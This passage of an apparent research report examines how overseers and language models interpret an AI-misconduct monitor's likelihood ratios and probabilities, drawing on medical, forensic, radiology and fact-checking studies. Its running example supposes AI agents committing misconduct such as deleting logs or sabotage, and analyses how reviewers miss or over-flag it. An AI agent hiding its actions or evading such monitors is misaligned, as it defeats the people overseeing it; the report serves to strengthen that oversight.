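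The displays also changed what doctors said they would do. About 65% of those with the plot and 64% of those with the tree would have treated the patient, compared with 56% of those with text alone. When Ben-Shlomo and colleagues adjusted for the probability each doctor had given, the difference disappeared for the plot but only shrank for the tree. This suggests that the plot changed decisions by changing the doctors' estimates.

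### What readers say they would use

Readers seem to prefer the posterior to likelihood ratios. The GRADE working group, which develops methods for rating medical evidence, wanted a standard table to summarise how accurate a test is. *Decision-Making about Healthcare Related Tests and Diagnostic Strategies* (Mustafa, Wiercioch and colleagues, 2015) describes how the group tried several versions, ending with one-on-one interviews with 20 people, most of them researchers. One version gave likelihood ratios along with the probability of disease before and after the test. Some participants thought it matched how clinicians think, but others found it slow to read. The interviews suggested that users would rely on the final probability and find the ratios difficult.

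The group also tried different ways of presenting an uncertain base rate. A table with three prevalence figures in rows confused people, and many asked for just one. After the group moved the figures into columns and described a typical patient for each, more people preferred two figures to one. A monitor could likewise show separate posteriors for "routine coding" and "security tests with internet access". However, the group only interviewed people about what they liked and did not measure whether anyone made better decisions.

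### Models as the first overseer

A company with more alerts than its reviewers can read will often have a language model read them first, so the model's mistakes affect which transcripts a person sees. Older models handled base rates badly. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. *BASIL* (2025) cites another study in which models' updates departed further from Bayes' theorem than people's did.

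In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed models the results of flipping biased coins. The models broadly updated as Bayes' theorem requires, and most of their error came from a poor starting estimate, as did the Istanbul doctors' error about cancer. The flips in the prompt also outweighed explicit statements about the coin's bias. If the same is true of transcripts, stating in the prompt that 1 in 10,000 transcripts contain misconduct may have little effect on a model's estimate when the transcript is long and alarming.

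Models can still update incorrectly when told to use Bayes' theorem. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) asked models to decide whether to convict after hearing from a prosecution or a defence. The larger models' judgments correlated moderately with the correct posteriors, but every model deviated from the theorem in some way, even with that instruction. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) also found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on evidence in a prompt, but concluded that current models could already handle complex updates with suitable tools.

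A model can also use a base rate itself and object when somebody else does. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) gave two models a problem about doctors and nurses, and both moved their estimates in the direction the base rates required. Both then rated a person who reasoned the same way as unfair, inaccurate and unintelligent. A company that uses a model to grade its reviewers' reasoning should check for this, because the model might mark down reviewers who handle base rates correctly.

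These studies used coins, trials and occupations rather than transcripts, so a company has to test its own model. Kahneman and Tversky's design works without anyone knowing which transcripts contain misconduct. The company runs the same transcripts through the model twice, once with a stated base rate of 1 in 100 and once with 1 in 10,000. The prior odds differ by a factor of 101, so the model's posterior odds should too. A transcript that gets 60% at the higher base rate should get about 1.5% at the lower one. If it gets 55% instead, the model is almost ignoring the base rate, and the company should treat its percentages as raw scores.

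## What people do with evidence strength

The experiments with doctors mostly gave people a base rate and tested whether they could do the arithmetic. An overseer who receives only a likelihood ratio must also supply the base rate, much as a juror does. Many forensic scientists want expert witnesses to report likelihood ratios to courts, so forensic researchers have run the most direct tests of how people use them.

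### The weight people give a ratio

In a typical experiment, people read about a case and say how likely the suspect is to be guilty. They then read or hear an expert's likelihood ratio and answer again. The effective likelihood ratio is the odds from their second answer divided by the odds from their first.

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 1% chance that an agent misbehaved. The monitor reports that its observation is 4,000 times more probable if there was misconduct, and the overseer raises the chance to 10%. The odds went from 1:99 to 1:9, so the effective likelihood ratio is

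(1/9) / (1/99) = 11

An overseer who starts at a probability of 1%, sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4,000 and ends at 10% has treated the ratio as if it were 11. The correct final probability is 98%. A second overseer who started at 1 in 10,000 and also ended at 10% would have treated the ratio as if it were about 1,100. Researchers therefore need each person's probability from before and after seeing the evidence, because the final probability alone doesn't show how much weight the person gave the evidence.

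*What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 papers in which people received numerical likelihood ratios. In all but one of the studies that compared people's answers with Bayes' theorem, the average effective ratio (the ratio implied by how much people changed their beliefs) was weaker than the stated one, usually far weaker. A stated ratio of one million often had a median effective ratio below ten.

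Changing the format didn't solve the problem. Some studies also gave the evidence as a random match probability, such as "1 person in 100 would match", or in words, such as "moderate support". Bali and colleagues (2021) tried all three formats for evidence with a ratio of 100, and the median effective ratio was below ten for each. Morrison and colleagues conclude that no format consistently brought people closer to the correct answer. *Current state*, a review of DNA evidence, describes a more recent experiment in which people read an entire expert report instead of a short extract, and the format again made no significant difference.

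### Distrust and awkward scales

A low effective ratio doesn't prove that somebody misunderstood the evidence. In *Lay understanding of forensic statistics*, Thompson and Newman (2015) gave 541 people a criminal case with either DNA or shoeprint evidence, and asked how likely an innocent person was to match through coincidence, laboratory error or planted evidence. Given their own estimates, people gave the DNA evidence about the right weight but the shoeprints too little.

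Such doubts can justify giving the evidence much less weight than the expert does. If a juror thinks the laboratory wrongly reports a match once in every 1,000 innocent cases, the match can't have a likelihood ratio above about 1,000 for that juror, even if the expert says one million. Overseers may discount a monitor's ratio for the same reason. To separate distrust from misunderstanding, Morrison and colleagues recommend asking people both for their own posterior odds and for the odds they would get by applying the stated ratio.

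The answer format also affects the results. Somebody who answers in whole percentages between 1% and 99% can't show an effective ratio above 9,801, however well they understand the evidence. Thompson and Newman had some people tick one of 17 options, which ran from "impossible" to "certain" through steps such as "999,999 chances in 1 million". For DNA evidence, their answers came much closer to the stated ratios than those of people who had to write down odds. Morrison and colleagues suspect that the people ticking options were choosing a position on the list, and would have chosen the same one if the numbers had been different.

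### A single step

People usually gave more weight to stronger evidence, but most of the experiments tested only two ratios that were far apart. Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013), in *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, tested three. A ratio of 450 moved people more than one of 4.5 did, but a ratio of 495,000 moved them no more than 450 did. In a later experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, people responded about equally to ratios of 5 and 55, and more strongly, but again about equally, to 550, 5,500 and 550,000.

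Morrison and colleagues suggest that people's responses may change in a single step, at a ratio somewhere between 100 and 450. They treat this as a hypothesis because it comes from comparing experiments with different cases and participants, and they recommend testing at least two ratios on each side of the step.

If they are right, overseers would distinguish the weak band (a ratio of 50) from the strong band. But they would treat a ratio of 5 like a ratio of 50, although only a ratio of 50 justifies a $50 review in the running example. They would also respond the same way to a ratio of 4,000 from one monitor and a combined ratio of 16,000 from two, although the correct probabilities are 29% and 62%.

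### Explaining what the ratio means

Experts usually testify in court in person, so they can explain the likelihood ratios they report. Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, tested whether an explanation helps. Participants watched a video of an expert testifying about whether a recorded voice was the suspect's. The expert gave a likelihood ratio of either 30 or 3,000, and some participants also heard the expert explain what the ratio meant and how to apply it.

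People who began at even odds caused a problem for the analysis. Suppose someone starts at 1 to 1, hears a ratio of 30 and ends at 30 to 1. They may have multiplied correctly, or they may have ignored their starting odds and repeated the expert's number. Someone who starts at 1 to 10 shows which they did, because the correct answer is 3 to 1 and repeating the number gives 30 to 1. The counts therefore leave out people who began at even odds and ended at the stated ratio:

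| Result | With explanation | Without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Updated correctly | 7 of 232 (3%) | 2 of 272 (0.7%) |
| Gave the ratio as their posterior odds | 31 of 232 (13%) | 47 of 272 (17%) |
| Neither | 194 of 232 (84%) | 223 of 272 (82%) |

Some of the people left out may have understood the ratio, so the true success rates could be higher, but they would have to be much higher to justify sending overseers a bare ratio. Thompson and colleagues did not regard the small difference between the groups as convincing evidence that the explanation helped.

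A better explanation might help more than the one in the video, which used a ratio of 4 instead of the ratio in the case. The video's first example also started from even odds, where the posterior odds equal the ratio, so it may have taught some people to confuse the two, which is the mistake it was supposed to prevent. An explanation for overseers should use the ratio they are given and a realistic base rate.

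Conversion charts haven't clearly helped either. In a 2002 study by Nance and Morris, people received a ratio of 25, and some also got a chart showing the posterior for each prior. Median effective ratios ranged from 4.5 to 9.0 without the chart and from 4.1 to 5.4 with it. A similar plot helped doctors in the British trial, but those doctors had been told which prior to use.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

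People commit the **prosecutor's fallacy** when they treat the likelihood ratio as the posterior odds. They read "the evidence is 4,000 times more probable if the agent misbehaved" as "the agent is 4,000 times more likely to be guilty than innocent". The second statement follows from the first only if guilt and innocence were equally likely before the evidence was considered.

Estimates of how common the fallacy is depend on the task. In the voice experiment, 13% to 17% of people gave answers consistent with the fallacy. In Nance and Morris's 2002 study, 8% of the people who received a ratio did so. Other researchers asked people whether statements containing the fallacy were correct. Among people who had received numerical ratios, 86% accepted at least one such statement in Thompson and Newman's experiment, and 93% failed to spot the error in Bali and colleagues' experiment.

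The lower figures are a better guide to what overseers would do, because they come from people's own estimates. Morrison and colleagues think that many people in the other tests may have agreed with a sentence just because it resembled the testimony they had just read. This still matters to designers, because an overseer could make the same mistake when paraphrasing the monitor's report in a case write-up.

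### The weak-evidence effect

People can also mistake weak evidence of guilt for evidence of innocence, which researchers call the **weak-evidence effect**. In the experiment by Martire and colleagues, mock jurors who were given a ratio of 4.5 became slightly more confident of guilt, as they should. When the expert instead described evidence of the same strength as "weak or limited" support for guilt, jurors became less confident than before they heard it. According to NASW's *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, more than half of the participants responded this way.

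Martire and colleagues measured the effect again in 2014 and found that it depended heavily on the format. It appeared in 64% of people who received only the words and 13% of those who received the number. The share was 32% among people who received the words along with the whole verbal scale, which showed them where "weak or limited" stood.

One possible explanation is that people take "weak support for guilt" to mean "guilt is improbable", a verbal form of the prosecutor's fallacy. If so, the effect could reverse when misconduct is rare. Someone who takes "weak support" to mean a 10% chance of guilt will lower their estimate if they started at 50%, but an overseer who started at 1 in 10,000 would raise theirs about a thousandfold. The jury experiments are therefore not good grounds for assuming that overseers will dismiss a report of weak evidence.

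### Errors in opposite directions

The prosecutor's fallacy makes a monitor's report look far stronger than it is, while a low effective ratio makes it look far weaker. At the example's base rate of 1 in 10,000, an overseer could reach any of these probabilities of misconduct:

| What the overseer does | Strong band (ratio 4,000) | Weak band (ratio 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Updates correctly | 29% | 0.5% |
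| Commits the prosecutor's fallacy | 99.98% | 98% |
| Uses an effective ratio of 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The errors lead to opposite decisions. Overseers who commit the fallacy will halt every flagged agent, because both probabilities are far above the 20% threshold. At $5,000 per needless halt, the 9,999 false alerts would cost the company about $50 million. Overseers who give every report a weight of ten won't open any transcripts, because 0.1% is below the 0.25% threshold for review. They will miss all 90 flagged cases of misconduct, at a cost of up to $1.8 million.

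The net effect depends on how many of a company's overseers make each mistake, so the company can't work it out from the published experiments. An average answer can hide both mistakes. If 29 out of 100 overseers committed the fallacy with a strong-band report and the other 71 used an effective ratio of ten, their average answer would be 29%, which is the correct probability, even though every one of them would be badly wrong. The company has to look at individual answers and the decisions that follow from them.

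### "Moderately strong support"

Some forensic organisations replace the number with a phrase from a fixed scale, or print the two together. The scale below follows a European guideline that Morrison and colleagues reproduce. The last column shows what each phrase would mean for a monitor at a base rate of 1 in 10,000:

| Phrase | Likelihood ratio | Probability of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Weak support | 2 to 10 | 0.02% to 0.1% |
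| Moderate support | 10 to 100 | 0.1% to 1% |
| Moderately strong support | 100 to 1,000 | 1% to 9% |
| Strong support | 1,000 to 10,000 | 9% to 50% |
| Very strong support | 10,000 to 1 million | 50% to 99% |
| Extremely strong support | Over 1 million | Over 99% |

Even though a strong-band alert provides "strong support" for misconduct, the agent is still probably innocent. An overseer who reads "moderately strong support" is unlikely to guess that the chance of misconduct is between 1% and 9%. The phrase describes the evidence correctly, but in ordinary speech it sounds as if the agent is probably guilty.

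Eldridge (2019), in *Juror comprehension of forensic expert testimony*, reviewed earlier research and concluded that people put phrases for evidence strength in roughly the right order but differ widely over what each one means. Scales also differ in the ratios they attach to similar phrases. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* points out that a scale used in statistics attaches "very strong evidence" to ratios of 30 to 100, whereas forensic scales use such language only for far higher ratios. The paper measured likelihood ratios for facial identification and found them modest compared with what organisations' phrases imply. It suggests that DNA, which can produce enormous ratios, influenced how people designed the scales.

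Results were mixed on whether words protect people from the prosecutor's fallacy better than ratios do. In Thompson and Newman's experiment, 26% of people who received a verbal phrase accepted a sentence containing the fallacy, compared with 86% of those who received a ratio. In the experiment by Bali and colleagues, the figures were 84% and 93%. This possible advantage of words is too uncertain to outweigh the weak-evidence effect, which was clearly worse with words.

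Morrison and colleagues recommend that future research focus on numerical ratios, and they advise against giving a phrase without a number. In a monitor's report, a phrase next to the number is harmless only if readers can't mistake it for a conclusion about the agent. For an alert in the strong band, "Strong evidence, but misconduct is still unlikely" would be better than "strong support for misconduct".

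### Judges, lawyers and investigators

Overseers will have training and practice that jurors lack, but studies of people who read forensic reports for a living suggest that these help less than one might hope.

van Straalen, de Poot and colleagues (2023), in *The interpretation of forensic conclusions by professionals and students*, gave fingerprint reports to 269 Dutch professionals and 96 students. The professionals were judges, lawyers, prosecutors, detectives and crime scene investigators. Each person read three short reports and answered nine questions about what each conclusion meant. Both groups averaged 6.2 correct answers out of nine. People who had read such reports before did no better than people who hadn't.

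Both groups did worst when the report gave a flat conclusion instead of a likelihood ratio. Many took "individualisation", the term for a definite match, to mean that the print couldn't be anyone else's. A flat conclusion is the closest equivalent to a raw alert, so a likelihood ratio may still be better than an alert even if people use it badly. Giving the ratio in words rather than numbers made little difference.

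The professionals also generally overestimated how well they understood the conclusions, according to an earlier analysis of the same group, *The interpretation of forensic conclusions by criminal justice professionals* (2020). A company therefore can't rely on overseers to report that they find likelihood ratios confusing.

de Roo, Stevens and de Poot (2025), in *The impact of institutional authority on forensic evidence evaluation*, tested whether professionals notice bad reasoning in a report. They gave 133 Dutch judges, lawyers and prosecutors one sound report and one that contained unsupported claims and two instances of the prosecutor's fallacy. Only seven people mentioned the fallacy, and 44% rated the flawed report as reliable. Nobody had asked them to look for errors, so more might have found the fallacy if prompted. But overseers won't get a prompt either. Neither courses in statistics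 nor the number of forensic reports people read each month made a significant difference to how reliable they judged the reports to be.

The laboratory's reputation did matter to people who remembered where their reports came from. They found the flawed reports more reliable with the logo of the Netherlands Forensic Institute than with that of an invented laboratory. Overseers may likewise be less critical of a monitor from a well-known AI company.

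Rassin, Arbiyah and colleagues (2022), in *Likelihood ratios in psychological expert opinion, and their reception by professional judges*, found that 79 Dutch judges had a satisfactory understanding of a psychologist's report written in likelihood ratios, both by their own account and on a test. Professionals can evidently follow a well-written report. But an overseer must also give the ratio the right weight, which is harder than understanding the report.

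### What feedback could teach an overseer

The professionals in these studies rarely find out whether they read a report correctly, because a court can seldom establish for certain who left a fingerprint. Van Straalen and colleagues argue that people who get no feedback may keep making the same mistakes. They cite experiments in which feedback improved people's judgments, especially among those who started out badly.

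Overseers are better placed because they can open a transcript, see what the agent did and compare it with the monitor's report. Reviewing 50 strong-band transcripts should be enough for them to learn that roughly three in ten contain misconduct. They learn much more slowly in the weak band, where an overseer who reads 50 transcripts has a 78% chance of finding no misconduct.

Overseers may also start from lower odds than jurors. Thompson and colleagues found that people with lower prior odds tended to have higher effective ratios, perhaps because people dislike ending up almost certain. A juror who starts at even odds has to become almost certain to give a ratio of 4,000 its full weight, but an overseer who starts at 1 in 10,000 only has to reach 29%. Overseers might therefore undervalue strong evidence less than jurors do, provided they actually start from the low base rate.

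Practice doesn't solve every problem that comes with rare misconduct. *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison* tested 116 forensic science trainees and found them just as prone as beginners to the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss things more often when they are rare. An overseer could learn what the monitor's numbers mean and still miss misconduct when reading the transcript.

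An overseer who learns from feedback that a likelihood ratio of 4,000 means a 30% chance of misconduct has learned the posterior for one base rate, not how to use the ratio at other base rates. If misconduct became ten times rarer, the same ratio would imply a 4% chance, but the overseer would keep expecting 30% until enough new reviews had proved them wrong. They would be treating the ratio as a fixed probability, even though the monitor reports a ratio so that overseers can apply their own base rate.

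## What people do with final probabilities

An overseer who reads "29% probability of misconduct" doesn't have to find a base rate or multiply anything. If they know nothing else about the case, they can adopt the number. But most overseers also read the transcript and form their own opinion, which they then have to combine with the monitor's probability. The main experiments on final probabilities test how well people do this.

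These experiments compare giving people a probability with giving them no AI help, a coarser signal or plain advice. None randomly assigned some people to receive a likelihood ratio and others a posterior, so they can't show directly which report leads to better decisions. More generally, Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

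### Radiologists and an AI's probabilities

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to judge chest X-rays. For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of various abnormalities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. In a two-by-two design, they worked with or without an AI's probabilities, and with or without the patient's clinical history, such as the referring doctor's notes and laboratory results. The AI had only the X-ray. Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the combined opinion of five chest specialists served as the correct answer.

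The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of its predictions with a radiologist's would have beaten 86% of them. When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their estimates were no more accurate on average. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

Gains and losses cancel out in the average. The AI's probability helped when it was close to zero and did harm when it was in the middle of the scale. It also helped radiologists who were unsure, but worsened the performance of those who were already confident that nothing was wrong. Someone who used the probabilities correctly couldn't do worse with them on average, because they could disregard any number that added nothing. The radiologists had seen the AI's test results and 50 worked examples before they started,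 so they had some familiarity with the tool.

### Why the help did harm

To find the cause, the researchers used data from 68 radiologists who judged the same patients with and without the AI. They described each radiologist's answer with the formula

**log odds with the AI = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(own odds)**

The formula adds the AI's likelihood ratio rather than its posterior odds because the radiologist's own odds already include the base rate. A perfect reasoner has b = 1 and d = 1, and uses the likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction *given what the radiologist already knows*.

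The best-fitting weights were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. With b = 0.26, evidence that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplies them by only 1.8. If overseers gave a monitor's strong band the same weight, its ratio of 4,000 would count as about 9, which is close to what mock jurors do with large ratios. (The X-ray predictions were much weaker evidence than that, so this is only an extrapolation.)

The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both were based on the same image. This mistake, called correlation neglect, explains the harm, which the low weight can't.

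An overseer who underweights the monitor's report but makes no other mistake adjusts their odds in the right direction, but too little. Suppose their own odds of misconduct are 1 to 10, the threshold for halting the agent is 1 to 4, and the report should multiply the odds by 5. A perfect reasoner reaches 1 to 2 and halts the agent. An overseer who multiplies by only 2 reaches 1 to 5 and lets the agent run, as they would have without the monitor. One who multiplies by 3 passes the threshold and halts it. Whenever an underweighted report changes a decision, the new decision is the one the full evidence supports. The overseer therefore loses some of the monitor's benefit but is never worse off on average than without it.

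Correlation neglect can make an overseer more suspicious when they should become less so. Suppose an overseer has noticed that an agent deleted its logs, and the monitor puts the transcript in its weak band. Across all transcripts, the weak band has a likelihood ratio of 50. But among transcripts with deleted logs, suppose 15% of the misconduct cases and 60% of the innocent ones fall in the weak band, because the monitor puts most of the misconduct cases in the strong band. For this overseer, the report has a ratio of 0.25 and is evidence of innocence. An overseer who uses the 50 will instead become more suspicious. Giving the report a weight of 0.26 reduces the 50 to 2.8, which still increases suspicion.

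The radiologists' results followed this pattern. The researchers sorted the judgments by how the AI's ratio, taken on its own, compared with the correct one. Errors run from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.22:

| The AI's ratio, taken on its own | Share of judgments | Change in average error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Points the right way and isn't too strong | 25% | −0.095 |
| Points the right way but is too strong | 52% | +0.032 |
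| Points the wrong way | 23% | +0.042 |

The researchers hadn't registered this part of the analysis in advance, but the version of the formula with both mistakes fitted the data far better than the alternatives. It was also the only version that reproduced the harm from middling predictions. They conclude that most X-rays should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction.

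### When the overseer and the monitor share evidence

An overseer who reads the same transcript as the monitor is in the radiologists' position. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much independence matters. Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each catch 70% of cases with a false positive rate of 1%. If one of them suspects the disease, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having it. If both do, and they judged independently, the chance is 83%. But if the doctor suspects it only for the reasons the AI did, the chance is still 6.5%.

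In the running example, suppose the monitor puts a transcript in the weak band because the agent deleted a log file, and reports a 0.5% probability of misconduct. The overseer opens the transcript, sees the deletion and treats it as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 50. This raises their estimate to 20%, the threshold for halting the agent. The correct probability is still 0.5%, because the monitor had already counted the deletion.

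Amin and colleagues measure this overlap as the share of the AI's clues that the person already has:

**λ = clues that both have / all the AI's clues**

Their model is about estimating a quantity rather than answering yes or no. The strength of each source is its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error and grows with the number of clues. Let τ₀ be the precision of the prior, τ_H the person's and τ_A the AI's, and let T be the sum of the three. A person who treats the AI as independent has an expected squared error of

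1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

The first term is what the error would be if the sources really were independent, and the second is the penalty for the overlap. Without the AI, the error is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H). Comparing the two shows that the AI always helps if λ is below one half. If λ is above one half, the AI helps only when

τ_A > (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1)

With τ₀ and τ_H both set to 1 and an overlap of two-thirds, the AI has to have a precision above 0.67:

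| AI's precision | Person alone | Person with the AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 1.4 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

The weak AI makes the person slightly worse, the middling one helps, and the strong one would do better without the person. In the model, people give the AI its full weight. The radiologists didn't, so the exact thresholds won't carry over to overseers, but the overlap between the person's clues and the AI's should still matter. An overseer who checks network logs or asks the user what they authorised adds clues that the monitor lacked, while one who rereads the transcript mostly repeats the monitor's work.

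A monitor can show the overseer its reasons by pointing to particular passages, but an overseer who sees the three most alarming lines of a long transcript may forget that the monitor picked them for being alarming. Guo and Spiess give a theoretical analysis of this kind of risk. They distinguish readers who ask why an algorithm chose certain facts from naive readers who take the facts at face value.

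### Counting the base rate twice

Overseers can also adjust a final probability for the rarity of misconduct, even though the probability already accounts for it. People who have worked with raw alerts know that misconduct is rare and most alerts are false, so when they read "29%", they may think they still have to lower it.

A probability of 29% is odds of 0.4. Multiplying by the prior odds of 1 to 9,999 a second time gives

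0.4 × 1/9,999 ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 25,000. Before the monitor read the transcript, the probability was 1 in 10,000, so the overseer has turned the monitor's strongest alert into evidence of innocence. The same mistake turns a weak-band alert's 0.5% into about 1 in 2 million. Both results are far below the 0.25% at which a review is worth its cost, so an overseer who did this every time would never open a transcript.

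Few people would do this calculation on paper, but even a vague discount can change a decision. An overseer who halves the odds "because these things are usually nothing" lowers the probability from 29% to 17%, which is below the threshold for halting the agent.

The radiology experiment didn't measure how often people count the base rate twice. The mistake would also be harder to spot there than in a company's transcripts, because abnormal X-rays are much more common than misconduct, and double-counting a moderate base rate changes the answer less than double-counting a low one. The risk is probably greatest when a company switches from raw alerts to final probabilities, because it will have spent months teaching its reviewers to distrust alerts.

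### Fact-checking with five kinds of help

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how much of an AI's probability people need to see. They paid people recruited online to classify statements drawn from Wikipedia as true or false. Of these statements, 65% were true. Participants could search the web, but the AI, GPT-4o, could not. The researchers calibrated the AI's probabilities before showing them.

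In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's exact probability for every statement. The researchers used the results to estimate a function, V(x):

**V(x) = the share of statements that people classify correctly when the AI's probability of "true" is x**

When the AI reports a probability x, someone who always follows it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. People were right 62% of the time when the AI reported 50%, so their own judgment added something. When it reported below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had followed it.

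V(x) also lets a designer predict the effect of displays that nobody has tried. This requires an assumption, which is that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see and not on its wording or on how the AI's scores vary behind it. The researchers tested the predictions by giving a second group five kinds of help:

| What people saw | Who decided | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only the overall share of true statements | People | 68.9% |
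| The AI's exact probability | People | 72.3% |
| One of three probabilities | People | 72.5% |
| Only the share of true statements among those left to people | AI when confident, otherwise people | 74.7% |
| The AI's exact probability | AI when confident, otherwise people | 74.9% |

All five results were within two percentage points of the predictions. The AI alone would have scored 73.3%, slightly better than people who saw its probability and made every decision themselves.

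People did as well with the three-level signal as with the exact probability. The researchers grouped the AI's predictions into low, middle and high, and showed people the group's average probability (24%, 57% or 81%). This works because V(x) is roughly made up of three straight segments, and within each one, people who see the average are right as often as people who see the exact probabilities. The experiment could have missed a difference of about one percentage point, but a larger one is unlikely.

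The running example also has three levels, with probabilities of 29% for the strong band, 0.5% for the weak band and 0.001% for no alert. The result suggests that the company would lose little by showing one probability per band instead of one per score. But people may respond differently to numbers so close to zero, and a company would have to estimate V(x) for its own overseers.

A newer AI, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, classified 86.4% of the statements correctly on its own. Using V(x), the researchers predicted that accuracy would be 83.0% if people saw its probabilities and made every decision. As monitors improve, overseers who respond to them as these fact-checkers did will increasingly make final decisions that are less accurate than the monitor's own.

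### Distrust and overconfidence

Both experiments found that people moved too little towards the AI, but the researchers traced this to different causes. They fitted similar formulas to the two groups:

| | Weight on the AI | Weight on own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reasoner | 1 | 1 |
| Radiologists | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| Fact-checkers | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The radiologists gave their own judgment about the right weight but gave the AI far too little. The fact-checkers gave the AI only slightly too little weight but were overconfident in their own judgment. They gave their own evidence a weight of 1.6, so someone whose evidence justified odds of 3 to 1 behaved as if it justified nearly 6 to 1. Of the statements they said were certainly false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the weight they gave the AI would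 have raised it by 0.1.

The fact-checking researchers suggest that professionals tend to know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. This is a guess based on two groups that also had different tasks and different AIs. In training, evidence of the monitor's accuracy might help overseers who distrust it, but overconfident overseers need to see how often they themselves are wrong. *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) found that AI help was worth more to people with accurate beliefs about their own ability, and most of all to people who knew their ability was low.

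Software can avoid both problems by combining the probabilities itself. In the fact-checking study, a statistical model that combined people's stated probabilities with the AI's was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the people who had seen the same AI probabilities. Overseers could likewise record their own judgments and let a program combine them with the monitor's, although they might exaggerate if they knew the program would adjust their answers.

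### Loan officers and a yes-or-no signal

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, found that giving people less information than the AI's exact probability can work better. They asked 150 loan specialists to approve or refuse applications and randomly assigned them to five groups. One group had no AI, and another saw the AI's probability that the applicant would repay. The other three learned only whether that probability was above a threshold, which was 30%, 50% or 70% depending on the group.

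The signal with the 50% threshold gave the best results. Specialists who saw it were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the full probability, and decided about 7% faster. They were also 6 points more accurate than those without AI. When given a choice, more than half of the specialists preferred a yes-or-no signal or no AI to the full probability.

A cautious specialist might refuse any loan applicant with less than a 70% chance of repaying, although approval is the right decision above 50%. If this specialist sees the exact probability, they wrongly refuse an applicant at 60%. If they learn only that the applicant is above 50%, they can't tell the 60% cases from the 95% ones, and may correctly approve them all.

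This seems to contradict the fact-checking experiment, where more detail did no harm. The two experiments differ mainly in what people knew. The loan specialists' own judgment did not improve on the AI's probability, so they could do no better than follow the AI, and a signal that made them follow it was bound to help. The fact-checkers could look things up and did better than the AI when it was unsure, so a signal that made them always follow the AI would have kept them from using what they found.

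Before opening a transcript, an overseer usually has no information that the monitor lacks, so a plain "review" or "don't review" may work best. After reading it and checking other records, the overseer has more information than the monitor and needs the probability to weigh against what they have found.

The threshold also has to match the decision. Dreyfuss and Hoong could use 50% because wrong approvals and wrong refusals cost the specialists the same. In the running example, the threshold should be 0.25% for "review" and 20% for "halt". *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion in theory. When review is costly, the best advice focuses on the beliefs at which a review starts or stops being worthwhile, rather than preserving fine differences between scores.

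### Icy roads and small probabilities

Weather forecasters also have to worry about false alarms, because they warn people about events that often don't happen. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, asked people to decide night after night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night brought a large penalty. Everyone received a temperature forecast and advice on whether to salt, and the share of false alarms varied between groups.

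Slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference to whether people followed the advice or to how well they decided. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both. This is the best evidence here that giving a probability can offset some of the harm from false alarms. However, people saw the probability alongside the advice, not in place of it, and a freezing night is a far more familiar risk than sabotage by an AI agent.

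A monitor's probabilities will often be much smaller than a forecaster's, and an overseer may read "0.5%" as "no". In the running example, reviewing all 9,949 weak-band transcripts costs about $500,000, and catching the 50 cases of misconduct among them is worth up to $1 million. An overseer who dismisses them all therefore costs the company up to about $500,000, despite being right on 199 of every 200 transcripts.

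Experience could make this worse. Hertwig and colleagues (2004) compared people who read a description of a gamble with people who learned its odds by trying it repeatedly. Those who read the odds gave rare outcomes too much weight, while those who learned from experience gave them too little. A new overseer might therefore take "0.5%" seriously at first, but stop after reading 50 transcripts with that rating and finding nothing, which is the most likely result.

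Showing the threshold beside the probability, as in "0.5%, and a review is worthwhile above 0.25%", is safer than making the number sound bigger. This shows the overseer what to do without exaggerating the chance of guilt. "Fifty times the usual risk" is accurate for a weak-band alert, but it is almost the same as the likelihood ratio and encourages the same overreaction.

### A confident number and a lazy review

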